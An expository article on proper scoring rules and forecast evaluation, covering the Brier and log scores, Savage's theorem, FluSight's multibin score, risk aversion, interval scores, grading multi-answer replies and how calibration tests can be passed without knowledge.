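# Scoring predictions when forecasters can hedge, submit many reports or choose their questions

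## What a proper scoring rule promises and what it assumes

A scoring rule is a formula that computes a score from a reported probability and the observed outcome. For example, if a forecaster gives rain tomorrow a probability of 70%, her score depends on that number and on whether it rains. Weather services use scoring rules to grade forecasters, forecasting tournaments use them to rank contestants, and people who hire experts can use them to set fees. When a forecaster's pay or standing depends on her score, the formula is also an incentive, and a bad one gives her a reason to report a probability she does not believe.

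Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that weather forecasters were "hedging" or "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to work out the weather. He proposed asking forecasters for probabilities and scoring them with a formula under which they can't expect to improve their score by misstating their beliefs. Statisticians now call such a formula a proper scoring rule.

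### Why the obvious rule rewards exaggeration

The simplest scheme pays the forecaster the probability she gave to whatever happened. If she reports 70% she earns 70 cents when it rains and 30 cents when it stays dry. That looks fair, but suppose she believes that rain has a probability of 65%. Her expected payment (the average of the two possible payments, weighted by her own probabilities) for a report r is

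0.65r + 0.35(1 − r) = 0.35 + 0.30r.

This rises with r up to 100%. Honestly reporting 65% earns her 54.5 cents on average, while reporting 100% earns her 65. Anyone who believes the probability is above 50% does best to report 100%, and anyone who believes it is below 50% does best to report 0%, so the buyer learns only whether the forecaster's belief is above or below 50%.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that this linear score, despite its "intuitive appeal", also fails for forecasts of a continuous quantity such as temperature, where it leads the forecaster to put too much probability on the values she thinks most likely. They find much the same fault in a related score that three meteorologists proposed in 1999. Wilson (2008), in *Another look at proper scoring rules for probability forecasts*, classes the mean absolute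 error of a probability forecast as a linear score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the same rule expressed as a penalty.

A scoring rule is proper if reporting her true belief maximises the forecaster's expected score, and strictly proper if nothing else does as well. In symbols, let S(r, 1) be the score for report r when the event happens and S(r, 0) the score when it does not. A forecaster with belief p expects

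p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0),

and the rule is proper if r = p gives the highest value for every p. It is strictly proper if r = p is always the only report that does.

A scoring rule must be strictly proper to give a forecaster a reason to report her exact belief. Border points out in *Convexity and incentive design* that a flat fee is proper, because no lie earns more than the truth, but it pays the same for every report. The zero-one score is a less trivial example. It pays 1 if the outcome that the forecaster called likelier happens and 0 otherwise. If her belief is 65%, she expects 0.65 from any report above 50%, so exaggerating neither raises nor lowers her expected score.

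### The Brier score and the log score

Brier wrote his score as a loss. He took the squared error of the probability for each possible outcome and added the errors up, so that 0 was perfect and 2 was the worst possible. For a yes-or-no question it is handier as a reward: 1 − (r − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The proof that it is strictly proper takes two lines. For belief p and report r the expected reward is

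1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r²

= 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The forecaster controls only the last term, and it costs her something unless r = p.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who believes p and reports r expects a score of p·ln r + (1 − p)·ln(1 − r). The slope, p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), is again zero only at r = p. For a forecaster who believes 65%, the expected scores compare as follows.

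| Her report | Linear score | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.750 | −0.693 |
| 65% | 0.545 | 0.773 | −0.647 |
| 80% | 0.590 | 0.750 | −0.708 |
| 100% | 0.650 | 0.650 | minus infinity |

In *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, Chun and Shachter (2012) call the log score less attractive as a contract payment because it imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who is certain and wrong. A designer can still multiply either score by a positive constant or add a fixed fee without changing the forecaster's best report.

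Brier tried his score on ten actual rain forecasts, and it rained after three of them. The forecaster's loss of 0.19 translates into an average reward of 0.905. Saying 30% every time would have earned 0.79, and saying 20% every time 0.78. A flat "no rain" every time would have been right seven times and earned 0.70. So a forecaster who can't tell one day from another does best to quote the usual frequency of rain. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to back them "is fooling nobody but himself".

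The incentive to report honestly is weak when a report is already close to the forecaster's true belief. Shading a report by five percentage points worsens her expected Brier score by 0.0025, and almost anything she wants from outside the scheme matters more to her than that. For very rare events the incentive nearly disappears. If she thinks a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance and reports zero, her expected score worsens by 0.000000000001. Under the log score, reporting zero brings an infinite loss if the disaster happens, but no contract can enforce that.

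### The convex curve behind every proper rule

These two formulas belong to an infinite family, and one kind of graph describes them all. The horizontal axis shows the forecaster's belief, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis shows her expected score. A given report earns one score if the event happens and another if it doesn't, so her expected score for that report is a straight line between the two. Under the Brier score, a report of 65% scores 0.5775 if the event doesn't happen and 0.8775 if it does, so its line rises from 0.5775 at the left edge to 0.8775 at the right.

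A forecaster who honestly reports her belief p expects a Brier score of 1 − p(1 − p). Plotted against p, this is a shallow U-shaped curve with height 1 at both ends and 0.75 in the middle. The line of expected scores for a report of 65% is tangent to the curve at 65% and lies below it everywhere else. The line for any other report is likewise tangent at that report. If she believes 65% but reports 80%, her expected score is on the 80% tangent, 0.0225 below the curve. This loss is the squared difference between her report and her belief.

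The statistician Leonard Savage gave his name to the general statement. Write G(p) for the honest expected score and G′ for its slope. Leaving aside technical conditions on infinite scores, a rule for a yes-or-no event is proper exactly when G is convex (bowl-shaped, with straight stretches allowed) and the payments are those of its tangents:

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) and S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r).

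A scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when the graph of its convex function G has no straight stretch. If the graph has a corner, any line that touches it there without crossing it can serve as the tangent.

Border calls the proof "surprisingly easy" and writes it out for any finite number of outcomes. The tangents to a convex function never rise above it, so if the payments come from tangents, no misreport has a higher expected score than an honest report. Conversely, if honesty is always best, an honest report's expected score at each belief is the height of the highest line there, and the upper edge of any set of straight lines is convex.

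The picture also shows why the linear and zero-one scores fail. Under the linear rule, the expected score from honest reporting, p² + (1 − p)², is still a bowl. But at 65% the bowl has a slope of 0.6, while the line for the report 65% has a slope of 0.3. The line therefore cuts through the bowl, and some other report has a higher expected score than the honest one. Under the zero-one score, the curve is a V, and all reports on the same arm share one line, so the forecaster is indifferent between them.

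The theorem lets a designer build a strictly proper rule from any strictly convex curve. Where the curve bends more sharply, the penalty for misreporting is larger. The Brier curve bends equally everywhere, so misreporting by four percentage points always carries an expected penalty of 0.0016. The log curve bends most sharply near 0% and 100%. Under the log rule, the expected penalty is about 0.003 for reporting 48% when you believe 52%, and about 0.041, or about thirteen times as much, for reporting 1% when you believe 5%.

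### From weather bureaus to a theorem

Probability forecasts are older than any good way of scoring them. Border traces them to W. E. Cooke, who began attaching rough probabilities to forecasts in Western Australia in 1905, over the objection of an American colleague that "our public insist upon having our forecasts expressed concisely". Brier's score came 45 years later. Border finds Brier's argument for it hard to follow, and the complaint has some merit. Brier's paper states that the best constant forecast over a series is the observed frequency. A proof that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their beliefs uses the same algebra, but with the forecaster's belief in place of the observed frequency. Border credits the first such proof for a particular rule to the statistician I. J. Good, who treated the log score in a 1952 paper.

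The computer scientist John McCarthy first published the general theorem in a short 1956 paper, without a proof. Writing to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that he had wanted to pay a weatherman in a way that made him reveal his actual subjective probabilities. He had also wanted the weatherman to run whatever experiments the buyer would have run at the same cost, and found that this amounts to selling him the buyer's business together with a fair side bet on the weather. McCarthy "had lost interest" by the time the mathematician Gleason found an error affecting the case of only two possible weather outcomes.

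Hendrickson and Buehler gave a full proof of the theorem in 1971, the same year that Savage's paper on eliciting personal probabilities came out. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces this work through to Gneiting and Raftery, who extended the theorem to general outcomes and published the final version of their review in 2007. Gneiting and Raftery think that Winkler and Murphy coined the term "proper" in 1968.

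### What has to hold for honesty to pay

The theorem's guarantee is only about honesty, and an honest report can still be a poor one. In *Elicitation for Aggregation*, Frongillo, Chen and Kash (2014) imagine that Bob reports an 80% chance of rain tomorrow and Carol reports 10%. Both are sincere, but Bob has spent the day studying radar images and Carol has only glanced out of the window. A strictly proper rule elicits both numbers, but the listener still has to guess how much evidence each is based on.

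Even the promise of honesty rests on conditions that practical schemes often break.

1. The forecaster gives one report. If she may submit several entries and only the best counts, she gains by spreading them over different answers, and if she holds several accounts or has allies, she may gain by coordinating the reports.
2. She answers every question. If she may skip some, she can raise her average by choosing easy ones, since an honest forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.99 where she is 99% sure and only 0.75 on a coin toss.
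3. Her payment rises in a straight line with her score. If the organiser instead gives a prize to the top scorer alone, she needs an extreme score more than a good one, and exaggeration improves her chance of getting it.
4. Her report does not influence the outcome. If it does, she can earn more by steering events towards whatever is easiest to predict.
5. Somebody observes the outcome. If nobody does, the organiser has to score her against other people's reports or a judge's opinion, and she gains by predicting those instead of the truth.

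Frongillo and colleagues also distinguish one-shot schemes, in which nobody knows the others' predictions, from sequential ones such as prediction markets. A forecaster who has read the earlier reports can still be honest, but her own report may largely repeat what the organiser already has.

The third condition also involves an assumption about the forecaster. Paying her in proportion to the score works only if she is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares about the average amount of money and not about how much it varies. Suppose the Brier score is her whole pay and she values money by its square root, so that four times the money is only twice as good. If she believes the probability is 65%, her best report is about 61%, and if she believes it is 90%, her best report is about 83%. Paying her the square of the score would correct this, but the organiser would have to know her attitude to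 money, which differs from one forecaster to the next.

Savage worried about this too. Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, reprints much of the practical section that closes Savage's paper. In that section, Savage observes that large payments make an expert think harder but also give her more reason to distort her numbers, and he puts his hope in small or "even purely symbolic" payments on top of an ordinary fee. This is probably the best general advice available, though it further weakens an incentive that is already weak near the truthful report.

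Savage was less hopeful about scoring advice that determines whether anyone sees the outcome. A geologist who thinks a site is dry may talk the company out of drilling, and then no one finds out whether there was oil. Savage called this an apparently "insurmountable obstacle" to using scoring rules in many decisions. His other examples were decisions not to risk surgery or admit a student.

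## Choosing a score for a single report: blurred forecasts, ranges and lists of answers

A designer can test whether a score rewards hedging without collecting any forecasts. She picks a belief, calculates the expected score of reporting it honestly, and looks for a different report with a higher expected score under the same belief. The score is improper if she finds one, but if she doesn't, she knows only that honesty is the best policy for that belief, and she still needs a proof to cover the others. The test is worth running even on scores that experts have designed and used for years.

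### Credit for near misses

Since the 2013/14 flu season, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run FluSight, a contest in which research teams forecast the course of the season. Teams give a probability to every possible value of several quantities, such as the week in which the season will peak and the share of doctor visits due to flu-like illness (in steps of 0.1 percentage points). Until 2018/19 the CDC graded them with a "multibin" log score, the logarithm of the total probability a team gave to the outcome and its neighbours, which were the values within one week for timing and within five steps for illness levels. Including the neighbours made sense because a forecast that misses the peak by a week is good enough for most purposes, and because the CDC later revises its illness figures, so the "exact" outcome can change.

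Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, showed that the score is improper. Suppose a forecaster is sure that the season will peak in week 3, 4 or 5 and thinks the three equally likely. If she reports this honestly, she scores log(1) = 0 for a peak in week 4 but only log(2/3) for a peak in week 3 or 5, because one of her three weeks then falls outside the window. Her expected score is −0.270. If she instead claims to be certain of week 4, she scores 0 whichever of the three weeks is the peak, so the false report never scores worse than the honest one.

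With a more spread-out belief the best lie is less obvious:

| Peak week | Her belief | Credited if she is honest | Reshaped report | Credited if she reshapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3% | 33.3% | 0% | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 66.7% | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 83.3% | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | 25% | 66.7% | 25% | 75% |
| 6 | 8.3% | 33.3% | 0% | 25% |

Honesty has an expected score of −0.447 and the reshaped report −0.375, although the reshaped report rules out two weeks that she considers possible.

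Bracher's general proof rewrites the multibin score as an ordinary log score. If the window includes d neighbours on each side, its total probability is 2d + 1 times its average probability. The multibin score therefore equals the constant log(2d + 1) plus the ordinary log score of a blurred copy of the forecast, in which every bin holds the average of its neighbourhood. (The proof assumes that the outermost bins are empty, which an organiser can always arrange by adding bins.) Because the ordinary log score is strictly proper, the forecaster wants the blurred copy to match her belief. Blurring spreads a forecast out, so she has to submit one that is sharper than her belief. In the table, averaging the reshaped report over three weeks gives back exactly the belief column.

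Hedging made forecasts too confident here, whereas it usually makes them vaguer. It could also change which week got the highest probability. Bracher found that a forecaster who believes week 2 has a 60% probability and week 3 only 20%, with the rest on later weeks, does best by reporting about 91% for week 3.

The effect is large enough to matter in a real contest. Bracher took the national forecasts that a strong team from Los Alamos had submitted for 2016/17 and reshaped them to suit the score. Their average score improved on all seven forecast quantities. For illness levels one week ahead, it rose from −0.30 to −0.19, equivalent to raising the typical credited probability from 74% to 83%. The reshaped forecasts were rows of spikes separated by gaps and would have been of little use to a health official.

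Bracher strongly doubts that any team gamed the score on purpose. But teams commonly tune their models to whatever score the contest uses, and automatic tuning can reshape forecasts in the same way without anyone noticing. The FluSight Network, a group of collaborating teams, did not reshape its forecasts, according to *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S*. Most of its individual models were tuned to the ordinary log score, but its combined forecasts were tuned to the multibin score.

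FluSight's organisers switched to the single-bin log score from the 2019/20 season. Osthus (2022), in *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*, attributes the change to the debate over propriety. The choice of score affects rankings. Osthus's own model, run after the fact on the 2018/19 national and regional contest, would have come second of 34 under the old score and fourth under the new one.

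A small flaw remained, because FluSight raises any score below −10 to −10 so that one confident miss can't ruin a team's average for the season. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, point out that a log score with such a floor is no longer proper. A forecaster who thinks an outcome has less than about one chance in 8,000 does better to report zero and spread that probability over the other outcomes. This raises her expected score by at most 0.00005, which is small enough to accept for the sake of a usable average. The multibin window allowed gains more than a thousand times larger, which were too large to accept.

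### Forecasters who dislike risk or have money at stake

A risk-averse forecaster paid in money reports a probability that differs from her belief, even under a strictly proper score. The forecaster in the last section, for example, believed 65% and reported 61%. In *Eliciting beliefs*, Armantier and Treich (2013) used theory and an experiment to study three sources of this bias: larger payments, a financial stake in the event, and the chance to offset the forecast with another action, such as a side bet. Their theory covers every proper scoring rule and every risk-averse forecaster, and they report "complex distortions" of beliefs.

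A worked example shows how two of these interact. A forecaster believes that an event has a probability of 65%. She has $100 in savings and values money by its square root. Her payment is the Brier score multiplied by either $1 or $100, and in some cases she also stands to gain $100 from the event itself, perhaps because she owns shares in the company concerned. These are her best reports:

| Her outside stake | Cash, up to $1 | Cash, up to $100 | Lottery for a $100 prize |
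|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 63% | 65% |
| Gains $100 if the event happens | 57% | 59% | 59% |
| Gains $100 if it does not | 72% | 68% | 71% |

An extra dollar is worth more to her in the outcome that leaves her poorer, so she shades her report towards that outcome as insurance. A risk-neutral forecaster would ignore the stake, because it adds the same amount to her expected wealth whatever she reports. Small payments remove the bias in the first row, as Savage hoped. They slightly worsen the bias in the other two rows, because a large payment for the score would at least make the stake matter less. An organiser who asks company insiders about their own company therefore has to find out about their stakes or ask someone else.

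### Paying in lottery tickets

The last column of the table shows the standard remedy for risk aversion. The forecaster does not receive her Brier score as money. It becomes her chance of winning a fixed prize, so a score of 0.84 gives her an 84% chance. If her overall chance of winning is w, her expected utility is

u(no prize) + w·[u(prize) − u(no prize)].

This increases linearly with w whatever her attitude to risk, so she maximises w, which is her expected Brier score. Economists call this method a binarized scoring rule.

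The argument assumes that the prize is worth the same to her whether or not the event happens. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) notes that every scoring rule, binarized or not, needs this assumption, and describes it as perhaps the biggest pitfall of paying people for their beliefs. In the table, the lottery fixes the problem in the top row but leaves the other rows about as bad as before.

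Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report honestly under lottery payment. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh that a random draw would select a red or a blue urn, and gave them the chance of red, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. The students then had to state that chance, so any answer other than the number they had been given was a false report. The prize was $8, and a student who reported q won it with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. Each student did this ten times, and each version of the experiment had about 60 students.

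All the students read that an accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. In one version, they also saw the chance of winning with each urn for any report they were considering. Those students gave false reports 41.5% of the time, about twice the 21.7% rate in a version without these figures, even though the incentive is supposed to produce honesty. Their rate rose to 52.8% when the true chance was not 50%.

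When students were shown the figures, their false reports leaned towards 50%, probably because this improved the worse outcome while barely lowering the overall chance of winning. With a true chance of 80%, an honest report wins 96% of the time if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these to 91% and 51%, and the overall chance falls only from 84% to 83%. Some students stayed at 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance. Students' measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning cut the false reports to 32.5% and removed the lean towards 50%. Danz and colleagues also offered the lottery pairs to another group without mentioning beliefs, and a large majority failed to choose the pair with the best overall chance.

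This kind of bias can change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of gender and competition and found that men were more overconfident than women if participants had not seen the payoff figures. They found no gap in confidence when the figures were displayed.

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, 2025) found that the results hold across different settings and tasks. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviews such tests and concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports. The practical advice for a one-off survey is to tell people that honesty maximises their chance of winning and to show the formula only to those who ask. Of the 60 students who were not given the figures, only one asked for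 the formula. This advice is harder to follow in a long-running tournament, where people learn the payoffs from experience. In a version of the experiment that revealed the payoffs only after each round, false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

### Ranges of outcomes

Many forecasts are ranges, such as "between 200 and 350 hospital admissions next week". If ranges are scored only by how often they contain the outcome, a forecaster can get the best score by always giving a range that covers every possible outcome, because widening a range never lowers its chance of being right.

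The interval score puts a price on width. The organiser fixes a level, say 80%, and the forecaster names a lower end l and an upper end u. Write α for the share of outcomes that should fall outside, here 0.2. The score is a penalty, so lower is better:

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the range).

The factor 2/α makes honesty optimal. At the 80% level it equals 10. If the forecaster raises the upper end by one admission, her penalty for width rises by 1, but her penalty for missing falls by 10 whenever the outcome lies above the range. Raising the upper end therefore reduces her expected penalty as long as the chance of an outcome above the range exceeds one in ten. Likewise, she lowers the bottom end until the chance of an outcome below it is one in ten, and the range then holds 80% of her probability. If she thinks that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely,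 her honest range is 10 to 90, with an expected penalty of 90. The expected penalty is 100 for the full range and 130 for the overconfident range from 30 to 70.

The organiser has to set the level in advance. If this forecaster could choose it herself, she would choose 0%, report the single number 50, and lower her expected penalty to 50 without knowing any more.

Bracher and colleagues recommend a weighted sum of interval scores for epidemic forecasts. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected US forecasts from many teams and asked each for a median and eleven ranges at levels from 10% to 98%. The weighted interval score multiplies each range's penalty by α/2, where α is the probability the forecaster puts outside that range, adds half the absolute error of the median, and divides the sum by a constant. Any other non-negative weights would keep the score proper. This format needs no bins, which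 are hard to choose in a new outbreak because nobody knows how large the numbers will get.

The weighted interval score also gives credit for near misses, as the multibin score was meant to do. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a quantity that turns out to be 190. The first has an average of 60 and a wide spread, and the second has an average of 80 and a narrower spread, so the outcome is far above both averages. The first gets a slightly better log score, because its wider spread leaves a little more probability at 190. The second gets a better weighted interval score, with a penalty of 88.9 against 105.3, according to figures published later in *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022). If the numbers are hospital beds, the second forecast was more useful, because a planner who prepared for its 95th percentile would have had 128 beds ready, compared with 118 under the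 first.

FluSight has since moved to this score too. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* uses it to grade forecasts of hospital admissions, and CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* uses it mainly to compare forecasts with those of a simple model that carries the current figure forward. An organiser can therefore reward closeness and still use a proper score.

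### Ranges of probabilities

A forecaster may also be unsure of the probability and want to say that the chance of rain is "between 50% and 70%". A range like this could help show how much evidence lies behind a forecast, which Bob's and Carol's single numbers in the last section did not. Researchers call it an imprecise forecast, and several have proved that no ordinary score can be strictly proper for it.

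Her belief no longer determines which report has the highest expected score. Under the Brier score, if the true chance is 50%, a report of exactly 50% has an expected score of 0.75 and a report of exactly 70% has 0.71. If the true chance is 70%, the expected scores are 0.75 and 0.79. Her belief allows both chances, so she needs an additional rule to choose between the reports. Averaging over her range leads her to report 60%, while maximising her worst-case expected score leads her to report 50%. Neither rule is part of her belief, and the organiser does not know which one she used.

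Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, attribute the impossibility results to this indecision and try to resolve it through the person who will use the forecast. The user also has to turn a range into a decision, and can tell the forecaster how, for instance by averaging or by assuming the worst. The forecaster then evaluates her own reports in the same way. Announcing one fixed method is not enough, because if the user always takes the midpoint, "50% to 70%", "40% to 80%" and a flat 60% all lead to the same decision and the same score. Singh and colleagues therefore have the user pick the method at random and announce only the probability of each, and they prove that a score randomised in this way can be strictly proper.

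In a simplified version for rain, the user tosses a coin after receiving the range, then acts on the lower end if it lands heads and the upper end if it lands tails. The user pays the forecaster according to the Brier score of the number used. If the forecaster judges each payment using the matching end of her own belief, she does best to report her true range, 50% to 70%.

That last condition is demanding, because the forecaster has to adopt the user's way of settling doubt even when her own pay is at stake. If she always prepares for the worst case instead, her best answer in the coin-toss version is 50% for both ends, and the user learns nothing about her uncertainty. The proposal shows that the impossibility depends on leaving the user out, but an organiser can't check how a forecaster settles her doubts or how she feels about risk.

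### Replies that list several candidates

Language models mostly answer in prose, and one reply can name several possible answers. This resembles entering a contest several times, except that all the guesses sit in one text. Suppose a model has to name the author of an anonymous pamphlet and gives Adams a probability of 40%, Brown 30% and Clark 20%, with 10% left for anyone else. The expected credit depends on how the grader treats lists:

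| Names in the reply | Full credit if the right name appears | Credit divided by the number of names | Full credit minus 0.25 per name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Adams, Brown | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Adams, Brown, Clark | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

A grader that only checks whether the right name appears in the text rewards the longest possible reply, just as counting hits rewards the widest possible range. Dividing the credit by the length of the list removes the gain from adding names, because the average of several probabilities can't exceed the largest of them. The model then does best by giving only its most probable name, as it would if asked for one final answer, and the reader does not learn that Brown was nearly as likely. A fixed penalty per name works like the penalty for width in the interval score. The best list then contains exactly the candidates whose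 probability exceeds the penalty, so the reader learns which candidates passed that threshold. If none does, the best list is empty, which amounts to declining to answer. To score the model's full set of probabilities, a grader can ask for a percentage beside each name and apply Brier's original formula, with one squared error for each candidate and one for "someone else".

These formulas need a grader that can pick out the names and match them to the right answer. For longer texts, developers often use another language model as a judge to mark the reply against a reference answer. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested such judges and other automatic scores on seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They checked whether the scores agreed with human ratings and whether rewriting a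 text could raise its score without adding anything relevant. The rewrites included appending empty filler sentences, exaggerating every claim, and softening every claim, so that "the method is effective" became "the method may have some merit". The language-model judges agreed best with human ratings but could be manipulated. A high correlation with human ratings on ordinary texts is therefore poor evidence that a judge's scores are safe to use as an incentive.

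Xu and colleagues had more success with scores based on mutual information, a measure of how much one text reveals about another. These scores rely on a theorem that rewriting a text without learning anything new about the task can't increase the information it shares with an independent reference. A program has to estimate that information, though, and the estimate can be wrong. The theorem also doesn't justify marking down every list, because "Adams or Brown" can tell a reader something that "Adams" alone does not. None of the six manipulations Xu and colleagues describe adds rival answers to a reply, and their robustness results don't settle how their scores would treat a reply that lists rival answers.

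Another approach turns the text back into numbers. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to students' reviews of each other's homework, building on an earlier method by Wu and Hartline. A language model extracts a list of points from the instructor's reviews, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct. It then marks whether the student's review agrees with each point, disagrees, or gives no information. A proper scoring rule scores the review on each point, treating "no information" as a report of the usual frequency.

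One scoring rule from this line of work discourages bluffing. Suppose that 20% of homeworks contain a certain error. A student who claims that the error is there scores 1 if she is right and 0.375 if she is wrong. If she claims that it is absent, she scores 0.625 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. Saying nothing scores 0.5. A student who has not read the homework expects 0.5 from all three options, so she gains nothing on average by making up a comment, while one who has read it and knows the answer scores more by giving it.

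A rule can be proper and still give marks that teachers find odd. Lu and colleagues search among the proper rules for the one whose marks come closest to the instructor's, or to those of a language-model judge. On their peer-grading data, the chosen rule matched both better than the earlier method did. The guarantee of honesty is exact only if the language model reads every review correctly. The three categories are also coarse. A student could write that the base case is "likely correct" and mean 70%, but Lu and colleagues left such claims out because they were rare in their data. A review that placed the error in "either the base case or the induction step" would have to count as a claim about each point or as no information on either. In the second case, it would earn the same score as saying nothing about them.

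## Testing a forecaster by calibration, and how an ignorant one can pass

A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is the most common check on a forecaster because it requires only her past forecasts and the outcomes. It is also useful in itself. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes an online retailer whose old sales model was badly calibrated, so the team that placed the orders had learned to buy more than it suggested. When a more accurate and well-calibrated model replaced it, the retailer lost money until the team adjusted. But good calibration does not show that a forecaster knows anything, and she can sometimes improve it by giving worse forecasts.

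### Repairing a record

Suppose a forecaster has given 50% on ten days, and it rained on only three of them. She now knows for certain that it will rain on each of the next four days. She can say so, or she can call those days 50% as well:

| | She reports 100% | She reports 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Days given 50% | 10, with rain on 3 | 14, with rain on 7 |
| Days given 100% | 4, with rain on 4 | none |
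| Expected calibration error | 0.143 | 0 |
| Average Brier score | 0.821 | 0.750 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between each stated probability and the observed frequency, weighted by the number of days with that forecast. The forecaster gets a perfect ECE by hiding what she knows, but her Brier score gets worse. The average Brier penalty, which is 1 minus the score, has two parts that add up. The first is the calibration part, which is the average squared gap, and the second measures how mixed the outcomes are among days with the same forecast. Her false reports cut the first part from 0.029 to 0 but raise the second from 0.15 to 0.25.

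Calibration can also rank forecasters badly when nobody is cheating. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) imagine weather in which it rains every other day. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated. Another, who says 10% before each dry day and 90% before each wet day, is miscalibrated, but anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would prefer her forecasts.

### Calibration without any knowledge

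Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of wet and dry days, if she may choose her forecasts partly at random. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that journals kept rejecting the paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and it came out seven years after the technical report.

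She needs the randomness because an opponent who knew a fixed method could make it rain exactly when her forecast was below 50%. Her forecasts would then be miscalibrated.

Foster and Hart give a simple procedure, which they call forecast hedging because, as in finance, one risk offsets another. The forecaster uses only multiples of 10% and keeps a tally for each. Every day she does the following:

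1. For each possible forecast, she works out its error so far, which is the frequency of rain on the days she gave it minus the forecast itself.
2. If any forecast has an error of zero, she gives that one.
3. Otherwise she finds two neighbouring forecasts such that it has rained too often after the lower one and too seldom after the higher one. Such a pair must exist, because the error at 0% can only be positive and the error at 100% can only be negative.
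4. She picks one of the two at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their errors.

For example, suppose she has said 40% on 20 days, with rain on 11, and 50% on another 20 days, with rain on 9. The errors are +15 and −5 percentage points, so she now says 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4. Rain would worsen her record at 40% and improve her record at 50%, and a dry day would do the reverse. The error at 40% is three times as large, but she is a third as likely to make that forecast, so the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel whether or not it rains. The remainder is proportional to the distance between the two forecasts. Foster and Hart prove that in the long run her expected calibration error is at most half the spacing of the grid, or five percentage points here.

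Foster and Hart suggest that "backcasting" would be a better word for this, since the method only keeps the past record calibrated. They also think nobody should be surprised when well-known forecasters turn out to be calibrated. The forecasting website FiveThirtyEight, for instance, reported that events it gave a 10% chance happened 9% of the time, across about 108,000 forecasts. Foster and Hart don't suggest that FiveThirtyEight hedges in this way, but its calibration chart alone could not rule this out.

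A tester can make the check stricter by also testing calibration on selected days. Suppose two wet days always alternate with two dry ones. A constant forecast of 50% is then calibrated overall, and on odd and even days separately, but it fails on days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. However, Foster and Vohra report a proof by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that a randomising forecaster can eventually satisfy every such check that a computer program could carry out, all at the same time.

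### Why every test with a deadline has this weakness

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that an ignorant forecaster can pass tests other than calibration too. Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of days and passes a truthful expert with a probability of at least 95%, whatever the true probabilities are. An ignorant forecaster who knows the test can then also pass with a probability of at least 95%, whatever the weather turns out to be.

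For a one-day test this is easy to see. The test has to pass a report of 50% whether or not it rains, because otherwise a truthful expert would fail half the time when the true chance is 50%. An ignorant forecaster can therefore say 50% and pass. For longer tests, the proof imagines a game:

1. Fix the test and the number of days, say 100. A "rainmaker" chooses the weather, and the forecaster chooses a method for turning the weather so far into a forecast for the next day. She wins if she passes the test.
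2. Suppose the rainmaker has to announce his plan first. The plan may involve chance, but it always implies some probability of rain for each day, given the days before. The forecaster can calculate these probabilities and report them. Since they are the true ones, she wins with a probability of at least 95%.
3. She therefore has a good reply to every plan. John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that if both players may randomise, the forecaster can do as well without hearing the plan first. So a single random choice among forecasting methods wins at least 95% of the time against every plan.
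4. One thing the rainmaker can do is fix the weather in advance, in any order he likes. The forecaster must therefore pass with a probability of at least 95% on each sequence of 100 days.

Von Neumann's theorem applies only when the number of choices is finite, and a forecast can be any number from 0 to 1, so Sandroni uses a later generalisation by Ky Fan. Hart applied the same argument to calibration in 1995, and his write-up shows that 1,000 days are enough to guarantee an expected calibration error of at most ten percentage points. The argument proves that a winning method exists without showing how to construct it.

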